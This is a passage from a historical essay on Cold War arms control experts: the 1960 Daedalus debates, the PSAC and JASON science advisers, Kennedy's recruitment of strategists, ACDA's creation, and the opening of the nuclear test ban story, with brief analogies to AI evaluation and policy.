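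The Academy also ran a summer study on arms control in 1960, with some of the same people. Economists, physicists, lawyers and political scientists then met regularly in a joint Harvard–MIT faculty seminar to debate the subject.

Three books followed in 1961:

- Brennan edited *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, an expanded version of the *Daedalus* issue.
- Schelling and Morton Halperin, who was then in his early twenties, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*. They described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, and counted reducing the cost of preparing for war among its aims.
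- Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, wrote *The Control of the Arms Race* for the Institute for Strategic Studies. Bull doubted that general disarmament was achievable or would bring peace by itself, and he stressed that arms control depended on political relations between the powers.

Brennan had already defined arms control broadly in his *Daedalus* essay, as a cooperative approach to armament policy that might even involve building more of some kinds of weapon. He thought a government should compare the dangers a measure would remove with those it would add. For example, inspectors might reduce the fear of cheating, but they might also irritate the host country or collect information that would help in a surprise attack.

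### Where the *Daedalus* contributors disagreed

The contributors differed most clearly over how much to attempt at once. Wiesner wanted a comprehensive system that started with low-risk steps and ended, ideally, in total disarmament under international security arrangements. He argued that countries that had agreed on the final goal would worry less about whether every step was perfectly balanced. Inspectors might also need almost as much access to check one limited measure as to check a whole system. The Soviet Union wanted considerable disarmament before it let inspectors in, and the West wanted inspectors first, so Wiesner proposed to plan disarmament and inspection together.

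Schelling preferred limited measures that were worth having even if nothing followed. He conceded that in a large package, the advantages to each side were more likely to cancel out. Brennan found comprehensive plans more attractive but thought limited ones might be easier to negotiate. William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia, compared a major power to an elephant crossing a doubtful bridge, because it would test each step and insist on being able to go back.

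Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, opposed a test ban, arguing that the Soviet Union could test secretly, especially underground, while the United States would keep its word. He agreed with the arms controllers that the United States needed a second-strike force, but claimed that more testing would produce lighter warheads and so make that force cheaper. Schelling wrote that it was not obvious whether further tests would mainly help governments protect their own missiles or destroy those of other countries.

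They also disagreed about small nuclear weapons. Teller thought the United States could use them to defend its allies and that such a war could stay limited. Brennan expected the losing side to respond with larger weapons. If one army gained an advantage with 10-ton weapons, he wrote, the other could cancel it with weapons a thousand times as powerful.

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament, but he admitted that neither superpower would accept complete disarmament soon. His practical proposal, which drew on the psychologist Charles Osgood, was for the United States to take a series of limited steps on its own, such as stopping nuclear tests or leaving a military base, and invite the Soviet Union to respond. Each step was to carry some risk without being crippling.

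Fromm's proposal was quite close to Schelling's idea of restraint without a treaty, since both wanted one government to act first and see whether the other followed. But Fromm hoped the steps would lead to disarmament, while Schelling wanted each side to keep a secure force. Brennan counted such unilateral steps as arms control, so the term could cover both positions.

Kahn was also hard to classify. He did not expect a disarmed world in the twentieth century, but he thought there might be a world government. Even a bad one, he thought, could be better than an uncontrolled arms race. He compared a world with many nuclear powers to a ball balanced on a cup. The ball might withstand every likely disturbance, but sooner or later an unlikely one would knock it off.

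### The disarmers' case and the replies

Many disarmers thought that nations with weapons would eventually use them, and that even if deterrence worked for years, one failure could destroy civilisation. The arms controllers could not dismiss this argument. Brennan, one of them, called the likelihood of a general war in the next ten or fifteen years "very disturbing."

Schelling replied that total disarmament would not rule out another arms race. In a nearly disarmed world, a little cheating could matter a great deal. Twenty hidden missiles make little difference when two countries each have 1,000, but they could decide a war when neither is supposed to have any. He also thought the disarmers had a double standard, because governments wise enough to disarm and never rearm might also be wise enough to keep weapons without fighting. He admitted that stable deterrence was a poor second best to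 a peaceful, disarmed world.

Fromm also objected that people who lived for years under the threat of destruction would become frightened and callous, and would lose the freedom that the weapons were supposed to protect. A more stable balance might even prolong their time under that threat. Schelling's game could not settle whether he was right, because its payoffs measured only whether war came and who struck first.

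### Objections from the advocates of superiority

People who wanted American superiority, and many other sceptics, doubted that the Soviet Union would keep an agreement. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, summarised their case in *Daedalus*. They thought that military forces merely reflected political hostility, so it was futile to limit arms before settling the quarrels behind them. They also thought that Communist leaders would break any treaty when it suited them. Teller argued that the peaceful countries' disarmament in the 1930s had given Hitler his chance.

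Schelling answered in his *Daedalus* essay that weapons could themselves create danger. In a crisis, two hostile governments with vulnerable missiles might fight a war that they would avoid if the missiles were protected. Cooperation did not require good faith either, since each side could keep to an arrangement because it feared what would happen if the other stopped. Brennan accepted part of the sceptics' case. He wrote that if Soviet leaders were firmly committed to starting a war, they would use an agreement only to prepare for it, but he argued from Soviet doctrine and behaviour that they were not.

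Defending Western Europe was a harder problem. The United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked its allies, even if the attack used only conventional forces. Some strategists argued that to make this threat believable, the United States had to be able to strike first and keep the damage from retaliation bearable. It would lose that ability if Soviet forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. An arms controller who wanted both sides to have a second-strike capability was therefore asking the United States to give up some of the protection it offered Europe.

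Brennan replied that the threat was already becoming less credible. Soviet retaliation might kill between 10 and 70 million Americans, so few people would believe that a president would start a nuclear war over a conventional attack. He wanted stronger conventional forces instead, and thought the United States could mobilise an army of 15 million if it had to. His answer was reasonable, but it meant that stable deterrence could require more soldiers and higher military spending.

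## Independent scientists with access to secrets: PSAC and JASON

Arguments about arms control often depended on secret facts, such as how small a nuclear test American instruments could detect. Most people who knew these facts worked for the armed services, the weapons laboratories or defense contractors, which had an interest in the answers. A few university scientists also had security clearances, so they could check official claims against the classified evidence, and they still had professorships to go back to if the government disliked what they found. Many of them worked through PSAC, the president's science panel, or JASON, a group of physicists who spent part of each summer on problems from the Pentagon.

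### PSAC and the test ban

PSAC's leading members had learned to work with the government during the Second World War, on the atomic bomb or radar. In *The Jasons*, a review of a book about JASON, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (2006) wrote that the war had shown how much physicists could do if the government supported them without directing them.

The scientists had also learned that building a weapon gave them little say over its use. During the war, some had asked without success for the bomb to be demonstrated in an uninhabited place before anyone used it on a city. Even so, most did not turn against the government, according to *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011). They thought they had a special duty to limit nuclear arms because scientists had created them, and they expected to succeed by persuading officials in private.

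After Sputnik, PSAC gave independent scientists a direct way to advise Eisenhower. Until then, he had heard about nuclear testing mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories, where opposition to a test ban was strong. PSAC gave him a second opinion from people with equally good credentials. The physicists Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi used their places in the new advisory system to press him towards a ban and a more moderate nuclear strategy.

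The case against a test ban was partly technical, which made PSAC's second opinion valuable. Edward Teller argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Val Fitch, a Princeton physicist who worked on test detection in the late 1950s, remembered Teller as a very persuasive and logical speaker (*Val Fitch*, interview by the historian Finn Aaserud, 1986). A president could hardly have judged Teller's argument alone. PSAC's scientists could tell him what instruments would detect and what they might miss, but whether to accept the remaining risk was a political decision.

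Two of these scientists, Fitch and Panofsky, also designed detectors that satellites could carry to spot nuclear tests. Fitch believed that later satellites used much the same design.

PSAC depended on the president's goodwill. A few science advisers publicly opposed an ABM system and a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted, and he dismantled the advisory system. Fitch, who joined PSAC in 1970, was still a member when Nixon dismissed the whole committee in 1973. Bridger writes that later advisers more often came from military and industrial work and frequently had to approve decisions officials had already made.

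### How JASON began

In the summer of 1958, some academic physicists spent three weeks in secret briefings on defense problems, in a program called Project 137 that John Wheeler of Princeton helped organise. Fitch, one of the participants, recalled that people started inventing solutions as soon as they heard about a problem. He and a colleague thought of sending radio messages to submarines by using the space between the earth and the upper atmosphere as a resonating cavity. They then found that Nikola Tesla had thought of it decades earlier, and that it would not work well enough.

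Wheeler wanted to follow this up with a full-time military research organization, but few physicists were keen to join. Three younger physicists, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, had a more attractive plan that let professors do defense work without leaving their universities. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that worked for the Pentagon, agreed to manage the group with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, started work in January 1960, according to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011). Goldberger's wife, Mildred, named the group JASON after the hero of Greek myth.

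### Choosing members and problems

A steering committee of JASON members decided whom to invite. The Pentagon usually picked its other science advisers itself, often from the defense industry. JASON members could stay for decades, so some remembered a program's history better than the officials in charge of it, who changed jobs more often.

Members heard briefings at short meetings in spring and autumn, and the steering committee chose problems that seemed suitable and solvable. In summer the group met for about six weeks, and members formed small teams around the problems that interested them. Fitch estimated that further briefings took up about 30 percent of the summer. Members could also propose their own problems. Richard Blankenbecler, a physicist who joined around 1960, told Aaserud (1987), in *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler*, that he tried this once or twice but had to give up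 because he could not find enough information. Even with a clearance, he needed an agency to show him the relevant secrets.

JASON's members were less dependent on the Pentagon than RAND's staff were on the Air Force. When Ed Barlow tired of Air Force problems, RAND had no other money to pay him. JASON members had university salaries, so they could pick another problem or stay at home. Blankenbecler said he had joined out of patriotism and that the fees were hardly worth the trouble. By 2004 members earned $850 a day, but Finkbeiner reports that industry might have paid them ten times as much. Time was a bigger sacrifice than money, and Fitch, an experimentalist who needed his summers for research, usually attended only about three weeks of the six-week summer session.

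Blankenbecler also followed a rule he had heard from the physicist Eugene Wigner, that a consultant should take money only for work he would never do as part of his ordinary research, because otherwise he would be cheating somebody. Some JASON members were less strict and did much the same work there as at their universities.

JASON's main job was to review work that outsiders could not normally see. Scientists usually find each other's mistakes through peer review, but the author of a secret report cannot send it to a journal. A small group of government scientists may therefore keep believing in an idea long after an outsider would have found the flaw. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion." When the army wanted a tank-mounted gun that would fire projectiles with an electric current, JASON concluded that nobody could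 make it small enough, and the Pentagon ended the program.

JASON usually kept to technical questions and left policy to others, while PSAC was closer to the president and gave opinions on what he should do. But JASON also prepared people for jobs like those at PSAC. Fitch, who later chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons, first learned about most of the Pentagon's major problems at JASON.

### Work on missile defense and nuclear tests

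Missile defense was JASON's biggest subject until the Vietnam War. Blankenbecler's first study was on how to defend missile silos. He and his colleagues worked out what kind of system might do this, how its radar would pick out a warhead, and how the attacker might respond. They then wrote a paper on how to defeat the system and found that defeating it was easy.

This is a good test of a defense, because a real enemy would also look for its weak points. Blankenbecler considered the paper one of JASON's more important contributions, but did not know whether any senior official had read it. When the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided against using an ABM system to protect the missile force, JASON's members were pleased and felt that they had helped, but Blankenbecler doubted it.

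JASON also studied whether a country could cheat on a test ban. Its members asked how to tell an explosion from an earthquake and how much a cave would muffle the signal. Blankenbecler took part in what he described as the first trial of on-site inspection, which the United States had demanded for about 20 years without trying it. Organisers hid clues across a large area of the American Southwest, including a buried tank that slowly leaked radioactive material, and teams searched for them. The trial worked fairly well, though the teams had trouble communicating. It ended when a helicopter crash killed a geologist.

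The trial led to a place for Blankenbecler on an ACDA panel under Panofsky. By Blankenbecler's account, the panel decided that cheating was impossible. He thought it was hard only for a government that cared about being caught, so whether cheating was feasible depended on politics as well as instruments.

In 1995 JASON considered a different objection to a test ban, that nuclear weapons might become unreliable if nobody tested them. It concluded that scientists could judge their reliability without tests. Panofsky reports a related finding, that a complete ban would harm security no more than one that allowed explosions too small to detect. Finkbeiner credits the 1995 study with allowing President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate later rejected.

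### Bombing and the electronic barrier

In 1966 JASON turned to the Vietnam War. One study found that American bombing was not cutting off supplies to the communist forces in the South. Blankenbecler recalled a fear that bombing might even increase the flow. He also recalled that JASON East, an allied group of older scientists from around MIT, had handled the bombing question while JASON itself worked on an alternative.

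The alternative was an electronic barrier. Aircraft would drop sensors along the trails that North Vietnamese troops used to reach the South. Other aircraft would then attack any people or vehicles the sensors detected. Blankenbecler thought the plan's real appeal was political, because a barrier that the armed forces could say was working would give the government an excuse to stop bombing the North.

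As with missile defense, someone had to look for ways to beat the system. Blankenbecler's job was to find ways through the barrier, and he studied the enemy's methods. He later felt that he had done the job badly and that a better critique might have stopped the idea early.

The Nautilus Institute, a research group that collects documents on nuclear policy, says that the bombing and barrier studies strongly influenced McNamara's view that the United States could not win. But the government continued the bombing. The scientists had wanted their invention to reduce the violence. According to Panofsky, the barrier never went fully into operation, and the Air Force used the sensors to help relieve the besieged American base at Khe Sanh and to support more bombing.

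George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and former science adviser to Eisenhower, had worked on the barrier for the same reason. According to Bridger, he was distressed by how the military used it. He resigned from government work but did not campaign in public.

### The report against using nuclear weapons

According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the third study began after the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official in the spring of 1966 propose using a nuclear weapon every so often to keep the enemy uncertain. Dyson and three other JASON members were appalled and decided to study the question.

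In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), Dyson, Gomer and colleagues kept their moral objections out of the analysis. They considered only attacks on military targets in the war zone and asked whether these would help the United States. They spent three man-months on the work and described most of their conclusions as tentative.

The first problem was finding targets. In war games, each nuclear strike on troops had caused about 100 casualties, but the players had committed large forces to intense battles within days. Real enemy units moved in small groups under forest cover. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew over a set of practice targets eight times and found none of them. The authors thought the war games at RAND and another research company would have ended in stalemate if they had run longer.

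Bridges and airfields were better targets. Nuclear weapons could also block forest trails by knocking down trees, but the enemy could clear most of the routes in a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once." A RAND study suggested that one nuclear weapon could do the work of about 12 ordinary bombing flights. At that rate, replacing the air campaign against the North would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

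The study then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas, each about two miles across and packed with soldiers and equipment. About 100 small weapons, delivered together from just outside the bases, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight. Guerrillas could probably deliver only a few, but casualties would still be extremely high. The United States therefore had more to lose than to gain from a war in which both sides used such weapons.

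*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* also warned that guerrillas elsewhere would try to get nuclear weapons of their own. It said the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic," as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but that does not show that the report was the reason. The report acknowledged that most military experts already opposed using them. It replaced an intuition with a detailed argument, which might have mattered if the war had gone worse.

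### What the war cost JASON

The public learned of JASON's war work mainly through the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971. Protesters then confronted members on their campuses, and Panofsky called some of the protests "quite ugly." The nuclear report caused particular trouble because its title led some people to think JASON had recommended the weapons.

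Members had already been arguing among themselves about the war work. At a 1968 meeting, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Fredrik Zachariasen led a discussion of whether it was unethical. Blankenbecler disagreed with them, because people were dying and he thought JASON could still do something useful. He later changed his mind and stopped attending. Aaserud found seven other resignations in the group's minutes between 1968 and 1972, though not all of them were about Vietnam.

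An assignment on rainmaking troubled Blankenbecler. Someone had asked him to look into it, and he thought he was assessing an idea. He had started reading about it when he was told to stop and keep quiet. He then learned that the military had gone ahead without him and was already seeding clouds to bog down enemy supply lines.

### Complicity or influence from within

Student protesters and some younger scientists thought the advisers were complicit in the war. An adviser who helps an army fight more efficiently shares responsibility for what it does, even if he privately wants peace. He may also stop noticing this responsibility. Victor Weisskopf, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recalled that his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in the daily work, and that it did not occur to him to quit after Germany surrendered.

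Panofsky defended the advisers. He believed most JASON members supported arms control at heart, and that the military knew this but valued their objectivity. He thought that if they left, the armed forces would make the same kinds of decisions with less rational advice. He admitted the position was awkward, and repeated a joke about a physicist who, about to be executed on a faulty guillotine, offers to explain what is wrong with it.

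Blankenbecler came to think that influence from within was mostly an illusion, because governments hired consultants to support what they already wanted. He complained that officials would announce that experts had studied a problem and then do the opposite of what the experts had advised, leaving the public to assume that the experts agreed with the decision. He wrote to IDA's president proposing that IDA accept no contract without the right to correct such misrepresentations. JASON's steering committee discussed the letter and the possibility of working for Congress, but the discussion seems to have led to nothing.

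The Vietnam studies partly support both sides. JASON did its best work when it tested other people's plans, as it did with bombing and nuclear weapons. When it designed the barrier, it gave the military a new tool whose use it could not control. Secrecy made even the good criticism easier to ignore. The finding that bombing did not work could influence McNamara, but voters and most of Congress could not use it while the war was growing. Outsiders who evaluate AI models under confidentiality agreements may face a similar problem.

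### Sponsors who could end the arrangement

JASON later took on other sponsors and added biologists, computer scientists and engineers, but it still needed an agency to hold its main contract. In 2001 the new head of DARPA, Anthony Tether, told JASON to accept three members chosen by the administration. JASON refused because the candidates did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the contract.

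The Pentagon was then providing $1.5 million a year, according to the Nautilus Institute, and the Energy Department and other agencies were providing $2.25 million. The non-Pentagon money also went through the DARPA contract, so losing that contract put the whole group at risk. In June 2002 the Pentagon office above DARPA provided a new contract. JASON had kept control of its membership, but it needed support from higher up in the Pentagon to survive.

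JASON nearly closed again in 2019. On 28 March the Pentagon announced that it would not renew the contract, which was due to end three days later. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), a spokesperson said that the department now needed only one study and that the change would save money. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part.

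This time the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, rescued JASON. It wanted three studies, including one on the aging of plutonium in warheads, and offered the group a temporary contract. JASON did not automatically favour restraint on such questions. In a letter reported in Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*, it urged the government to resume making plutonium cores as quickly as possible.

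Members of Congress from both parties also objected to the cancellation. In December 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Federation later reported that the Pentagon still requested no money for the group in its 2021 budget, and that the House added $3 million.

The nonprofit MITRE Corporation now manages JASON under a Pentagon contract that was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon asked which organizations might want to take over the work, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centers because it wanted unbiased advice. JASON had about 70 members at the time. Its manager must handle members' security clearances and run a secure facility for highly classified material, according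 to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Without a manager, the members could not do most of their work.

Some support continued after the August deadline. In March the Pentagon had given MITRE a one-year order, worth up to $7.0 million, to manage the program until 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). But agencies order new studies separately, through the main contract. The Pentagon had already extended that contract's ordering period once, from March to August, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*. It does not appear to have announced a successor contract by early December 2026.

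## How the Kennedy administration recruited the experts

Schelling and Morton Halperin were still writing *Strategy and Arms Control* when John F. Kennedy won the presidency in November 1960. They tried out chapters on the Harvard–MIT faculty seminar, whose members included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen, Carl Kaysen and Abram Chayes. All five soon took important posts in the new administration, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. Schelling recalled that the book reached Kennedy's officials within two weeks of the inauguration. Many already knew its argument from the seminar.

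### What Kennedy inherited

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 and had stopped testing in the meantime. They came close to an agreement in 1960, but the talks lost momentum after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

Kennedy also inherited PSAC and the Committee of Principals, which Eisenhower's administration had set up in August 1958 to coordinate arms control policy. The secretary of state chaired the committee. *The emergence of cooperation* lists the other original members as the secretary of defense, the president's science adviser and the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. Kennedy's science adviser would therefore sit on the committee with the people who ran the weapons programs.

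In 1960 the State Department gathered its supporters of a test ban into a small Disarmament Administration. Goodby, a diplomat who worked on the test ban, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Eisenhower's officials created the Disarmament Administration mainly to answer Kennedy's charge that they had neglected arms control. He recalls that the department had experienced negotiators but lacked a good team of scientists.

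Kennedy was interested in arms control from the start, according to a diplomat's recollections in ADST's *Stopping the Madness Through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016). By April 1961 he had decided to keep seeking a complete nuclear test ban, as Eisenhower had. The policy stayed much the same at first, but Kennedy put more people who understood arms control near the top of the government and asked Congress for a separate arms control agency.

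### Who took office

| Person | Came from | Post under Kennedy | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From RAND** | | | |
| Charles Hitch | Head of RAND's economics division | Pentagon comptroller | How the Pentagon budgeted for weapons |
| Alain Enthoven | RAND economist, already at the Pentagon | Hitch's deputy for systems analysis | How many missiles and bombers to buy |
| Henry Rowen | RAND economist | Deputy assistant secretary in ISA, the Pentagon's international security office | Nuclear strategy and the defense of Europe |
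| **From universities and laboratories** | | | |
| McGeorge Bundy | Harvard dean | National security adviser | Coordinating nuclear policy, including the test ban |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist | Bundy's deputy | The test ban |
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT engineer | Science adviser and chairman of PSAC | The test ban and missile defense |
| John McNaughton | Harvard law professor | Arms control deputy in ISA, then Pentagon general counsel | The Pentagon's arms control policy |
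| Herbert York | Former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory | Pentagon research director until early 1961, then an outside adviser | The test ban and missile defense |
| Jack Ruina | University of Illinois engineer, already at the Pentagon | Director of ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Missile defense and test detection |
| **From neither** | | | |
| Paul Nitze | Former State Department official, based at a graduate school in Washington | Assistant secretary in charge of ISA | Berlin, nuclear policy and the test ban |

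The RAND economists went to the Pentagon, where they could apply systems analysis to real budgets. Bundy, Kaysen and Wiesner went to the White House, where departments brought their disagreements. But the two groups already overlapped, since Rowen had attended the Harvard–MIT seminar. Kennedy also promoted or kept some experts who had joined the Pentagon under Eisenhower, such as York, Ruina and Enthoven.

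Chance affected who got which job. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, Kennedy first let him choose between three posts, including national security adviser. Nitze, who believed that the United States needed nuclear superiority, turned that one down because he thought it unimportant. It went to Bundy, Kennedy's second choice, who made it one of the most powerful jobs in Washington. Nitze chose to be deputy secretary of defense, but the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to pick his own deputy, so Nitze got ISA instead.

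ISA was still a good place to influence policy. It handled military aid and relations with allies, like a small State Department inside the Pentagon. Nitze reported directly to McNamara and went with him to National Security Council meetings.

Some experts had influence without a senior post. William Kaufmann, the RAND advocate of counterforce, became a Pentagon consultant in 1961 and wrote speeches and memoranda for McNamara. He called himself a ghost-writer, but Li (2016), in a thesis on his career, argues that his freedom in drafting let him shape policy. Schelling stayed at Harvard and ran crisis games for the Pentagon from September 1961 to October 1963. Arms Control Wonk (2017) describes the games as three-day events at Camp David, the president's country retreat, with players as senior as Attorney General Robert Kennedy. They let officials who might never read Schelling's *The Strategy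 of Conflict* work through the kind of crisis it described.

### How McNaughton became the Pentagon's arms control deputy

Nitze wanted Schelling as his deputy for arms control. Schelling declined and recommended McNaughton, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). When McNaughton said he knew nothing about arms control, Schelling offered to teach him, and did.

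McNaughton was being a little modest. Schelling had already persuaded him to join the Harvard–MIT seminar in the autumn of 1960, according to the biographical account *Harvard, Havana and Nukes* (2010). McNaughton then took a year's leave from Harvard, worked as a consultant in ISA, and became Nitze's deputy in October 1961, which made him the Pentagon's senior arms control official about a year after he entered the field.

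He could do this partly because there was not much to learn. The field's main books had just appeared, and one of their authors was teaching him. His legal training also suited a job that involved drafting proposals and getting departments to agree on them. He did not have to know how to build a seismograph, because government scientists could tell him what one would detect.

But the scientists did not always agree, and a capable outsider could learn enough to ask good questions and still be unable to tell which expert to believe. Nitze once complained to McNamara that the scientists were giving him different answers about how to place sensors to monitor a test ban. McNamara told him to write 50 important issues on 50 cards, gather the experts on each one, and make 50 decisions. Nitze followed this advice but later admitted that a number of the decisions had been wrong.

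McNaughton got this job because his colleague Schelling recommended him. Nitze trusted Schelling's judgement, so Schelling could influence the Pentagon's choice without leaving Harvard. McNamara, however, recalled that the Pentagon had reached out "far and wide" for talented people, and he pointed out that McNaughton had been both a Rhodes scholar and on the Harvard law review. Hiring by recommendation was quick, but it favoured people the network already knew. It also gave the Pentagon an arms control official who had learned much of the subject from Schelling and might have trouble noticing Schelling's mistakes.

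There was soon a lull in arms control, and McNaughton became the Pentagon's general counsel in July 1962. The State Department's *List of Persons* shows Arthur Barber in the arms control post, so the job continued after McNaughton left. At ten o'clock on the night of 19 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara asked McNaughton whether he would start work at once. For the next three days and nights, McNaughton led the drafting sessions for the proclamation of a naval quarantine and the procedures for American ships. His Navy service probably helped him more than anything he had learned about arms control.

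His career is encouraging for anyone who runs an AI policy fellowship, but he is only one example and was already an accomplished lawyer when he started.

### ACDA's creation and its limits

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, at the administration's request. John McCloy, an elder statesman with ties to both parties, had spent the preceding months advising Kennedy on arms control and on what kind of agency to set up. The agency's first director, William Foster, was a Republican businessman who had led the American delegation at the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference. Critics could not easily dismiss either man as a dreamer. An early leader of the agency, writing in The Foreign Service Journal's *Arms Control Diplomacy*, recalled that most people had regarded arms control as "a sort of pastime" until Kennedy's support made it respectable.

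The agency took over the diplomats from the Disarmament Administration and recruited the scientists the State Department had lacked. Franklin Long, a chemist, ran its science bureau. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, was good at dealing with Congress. ACDA could conduct research, draft treaties and negotiate, and its director had the right to advise the president.

*Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014) treats the agency as one of the institutions that arms controllers built to support their own expertise. It gave them a full-time arms control staff, which individual appointments could not. Bundy or McNamara might support a test ban, but both also had to deal with Berlin, Cuba and much else, while ACDA's officials could spend the summer of 1962 preparing treaty texts that hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to accept.

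But ACDA had no weapons or armed forces of its own, and its staff was tiny compared with those of the other departments. It had to take its treaty drafts to the Committee of Principals, where officials from those departments could object. The law that created ACDA also barred the government from agreeing to reduce American arms except through a treaty or further legislation, so Congress kept a veto over any substantial agreement to do so.

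Even ACDA's allies did not always see it as independent. White House staff usually called its papers "State Department" papers, according to Goodby. ACDA officials also had to defend the agency in Congress. In 1962 the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, part of the committee that oversaw the armed forces, called Foster, Fisher and Long to testify. Nitze and McNaughton appeared for the Pentagon at the same hearing.

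Goodby thought ACDA could work well only if the president protected its right to disagree with other departments and its leaders were willing to use that right. He had worked at ACDA and had reason to think highly of it, but his account also explains why it was fragile, since a president who lost interest could ignore it without changing the law. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written after the Cold War, found that ACDA had lost experienced staff, much of its ability to fund research and most of its role in negotiations. The State Department absorbed it in 1999.

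### The officers' case against the civilian analysts

McNamara's RAND economists, whom the press called the "Whiz Kids," had far more immediate power than ACDA because they worked on the defense budget. Until 1961 each service largely planned its own spending. The Air Force's missiles and the Navy's missile submarines did much the same job, but nobody had to compare them. Hitch grouped weapons by purpose and projected their costs several years ahead. Enthoven's analysts could then ask how much another hundred missiles would add.

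Additional weapons often added very little. According to figures that McNamara published later in the decade, 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy about 76 percent of its industry, and 800 would destroy about 77 percent. An Air Force planner who wanted the second 400 had to justify them by some other use.

Many officers resented this because they had fought in wars, while most of the analysts had never commanded anything. General Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, complained publicly in 1963 that the young professors and mathematicians were overconfident and lacked the worldliness to face the Soviet Union. Officers also argued that the analysts' calculations left out morale, leadership and the confusion of battle. If a secretary of defense could use a civilian's study to overrule the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then the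 people responsible for winning a war would no longer decide what they needed to fight it.

They also disliked the civilians' conclusions. Nitze apparently lectured General Curtis LeMay at Strategic Air Command headquarters on Bernard Brodie's view that atomic weapons should deter wars, not win them. Soon afterwards, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, an unnamed general told *Newsweek* that Nitze wanted to "throw the A-bombs out and fight with bayonets." This was unfair, because Nitze wanted nuclear superiority as well as more conventional forces.

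The analysts answered that experience of earlier wars was a poor guide to nuclear war. Enthoven is said to have told one general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. They also pointed out that each service had an interest in promoting its own weapons, so a secretary who relied on military advice would hear competing arguments for them. A written analysis at least showed its assumptions, so officers could challenge them.

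These were good replies on questions of cost or of how many missiles would survive an attack, where the analysts had already found things at RAND that the Air Force had missed. The replies were weaker on how a frightened government would behave, because McNamara could use systems analysis to compare two missiles but not to predict whether Khrushchev would back down. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought the strategists had influenced defense thinking enormously and often for the better, but that they knew little more than generals about preventing war and had "no political answers."

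### Why arms controllers could support more missiles

Kennedy's administration expanded its missile forces while seeking a test ban, and some of the same people worked on both. This was consistent with Schelling's theory, because many of the new missiles were for submarines and underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack. Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that Schelling and Halperin meant arms control to be part of military strategy, not an alternative to it.

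People could also support both policies for other reasons. In a report he delivered the day after Kennedy's election, Nitze asked whether the United States should seek the ability to win a nuclear war or only deny that ability to the Soviet Union. The report also called for a senior official to handle nuclear matters, a job much like the one Foster later got. Nitze could support talks as long as they preserved American strength.

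Benjamin Wilson is less charitable. In the Harvard Gazette interview about *Strange Stability*, he argued that strategists often used the idea of stability to justify policies they already preferred, and that the science advisers always wanted more weapons research. The Harvard Crimson similarly criticized Schelling and Halperin, saying their work at Harvard stayed within the limits of American arms policy. The Kennedy administration, which was buying missiles, could appoint such people without changing its policy.

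The recruits did not all want the same thing. Wiesner had trained in control systems. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, he wanted comprehensive arms control that would keep correcting the arms race over time, much as a feedback system corrects a machine. He used "stability" to mean this ongoing correction rather than a fixed balance of deterrence. In the White House, he and Kaysen argued for fewer missiles than McNamara requested, but Kennedy sided with McNamara.

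## The test ban negotiations, 1958–1963

When Kennedy's advisers took up the test ban in 1961, scientists had been arguing for more than two years about how to detect secret tests. The campaign for a ban had grown after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat and made all 23 of its crew ill. According to Bridger, some scientists also hoped that a ban would slow the arms race. David Inglis, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued in 1954 that without tests the superpowers would develop new weapons more slowly and other countries could not develop hydrogen bombs.

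The American government would not agree to a full ban unless it could detect cheating, and the hardest tests to detect were underground.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

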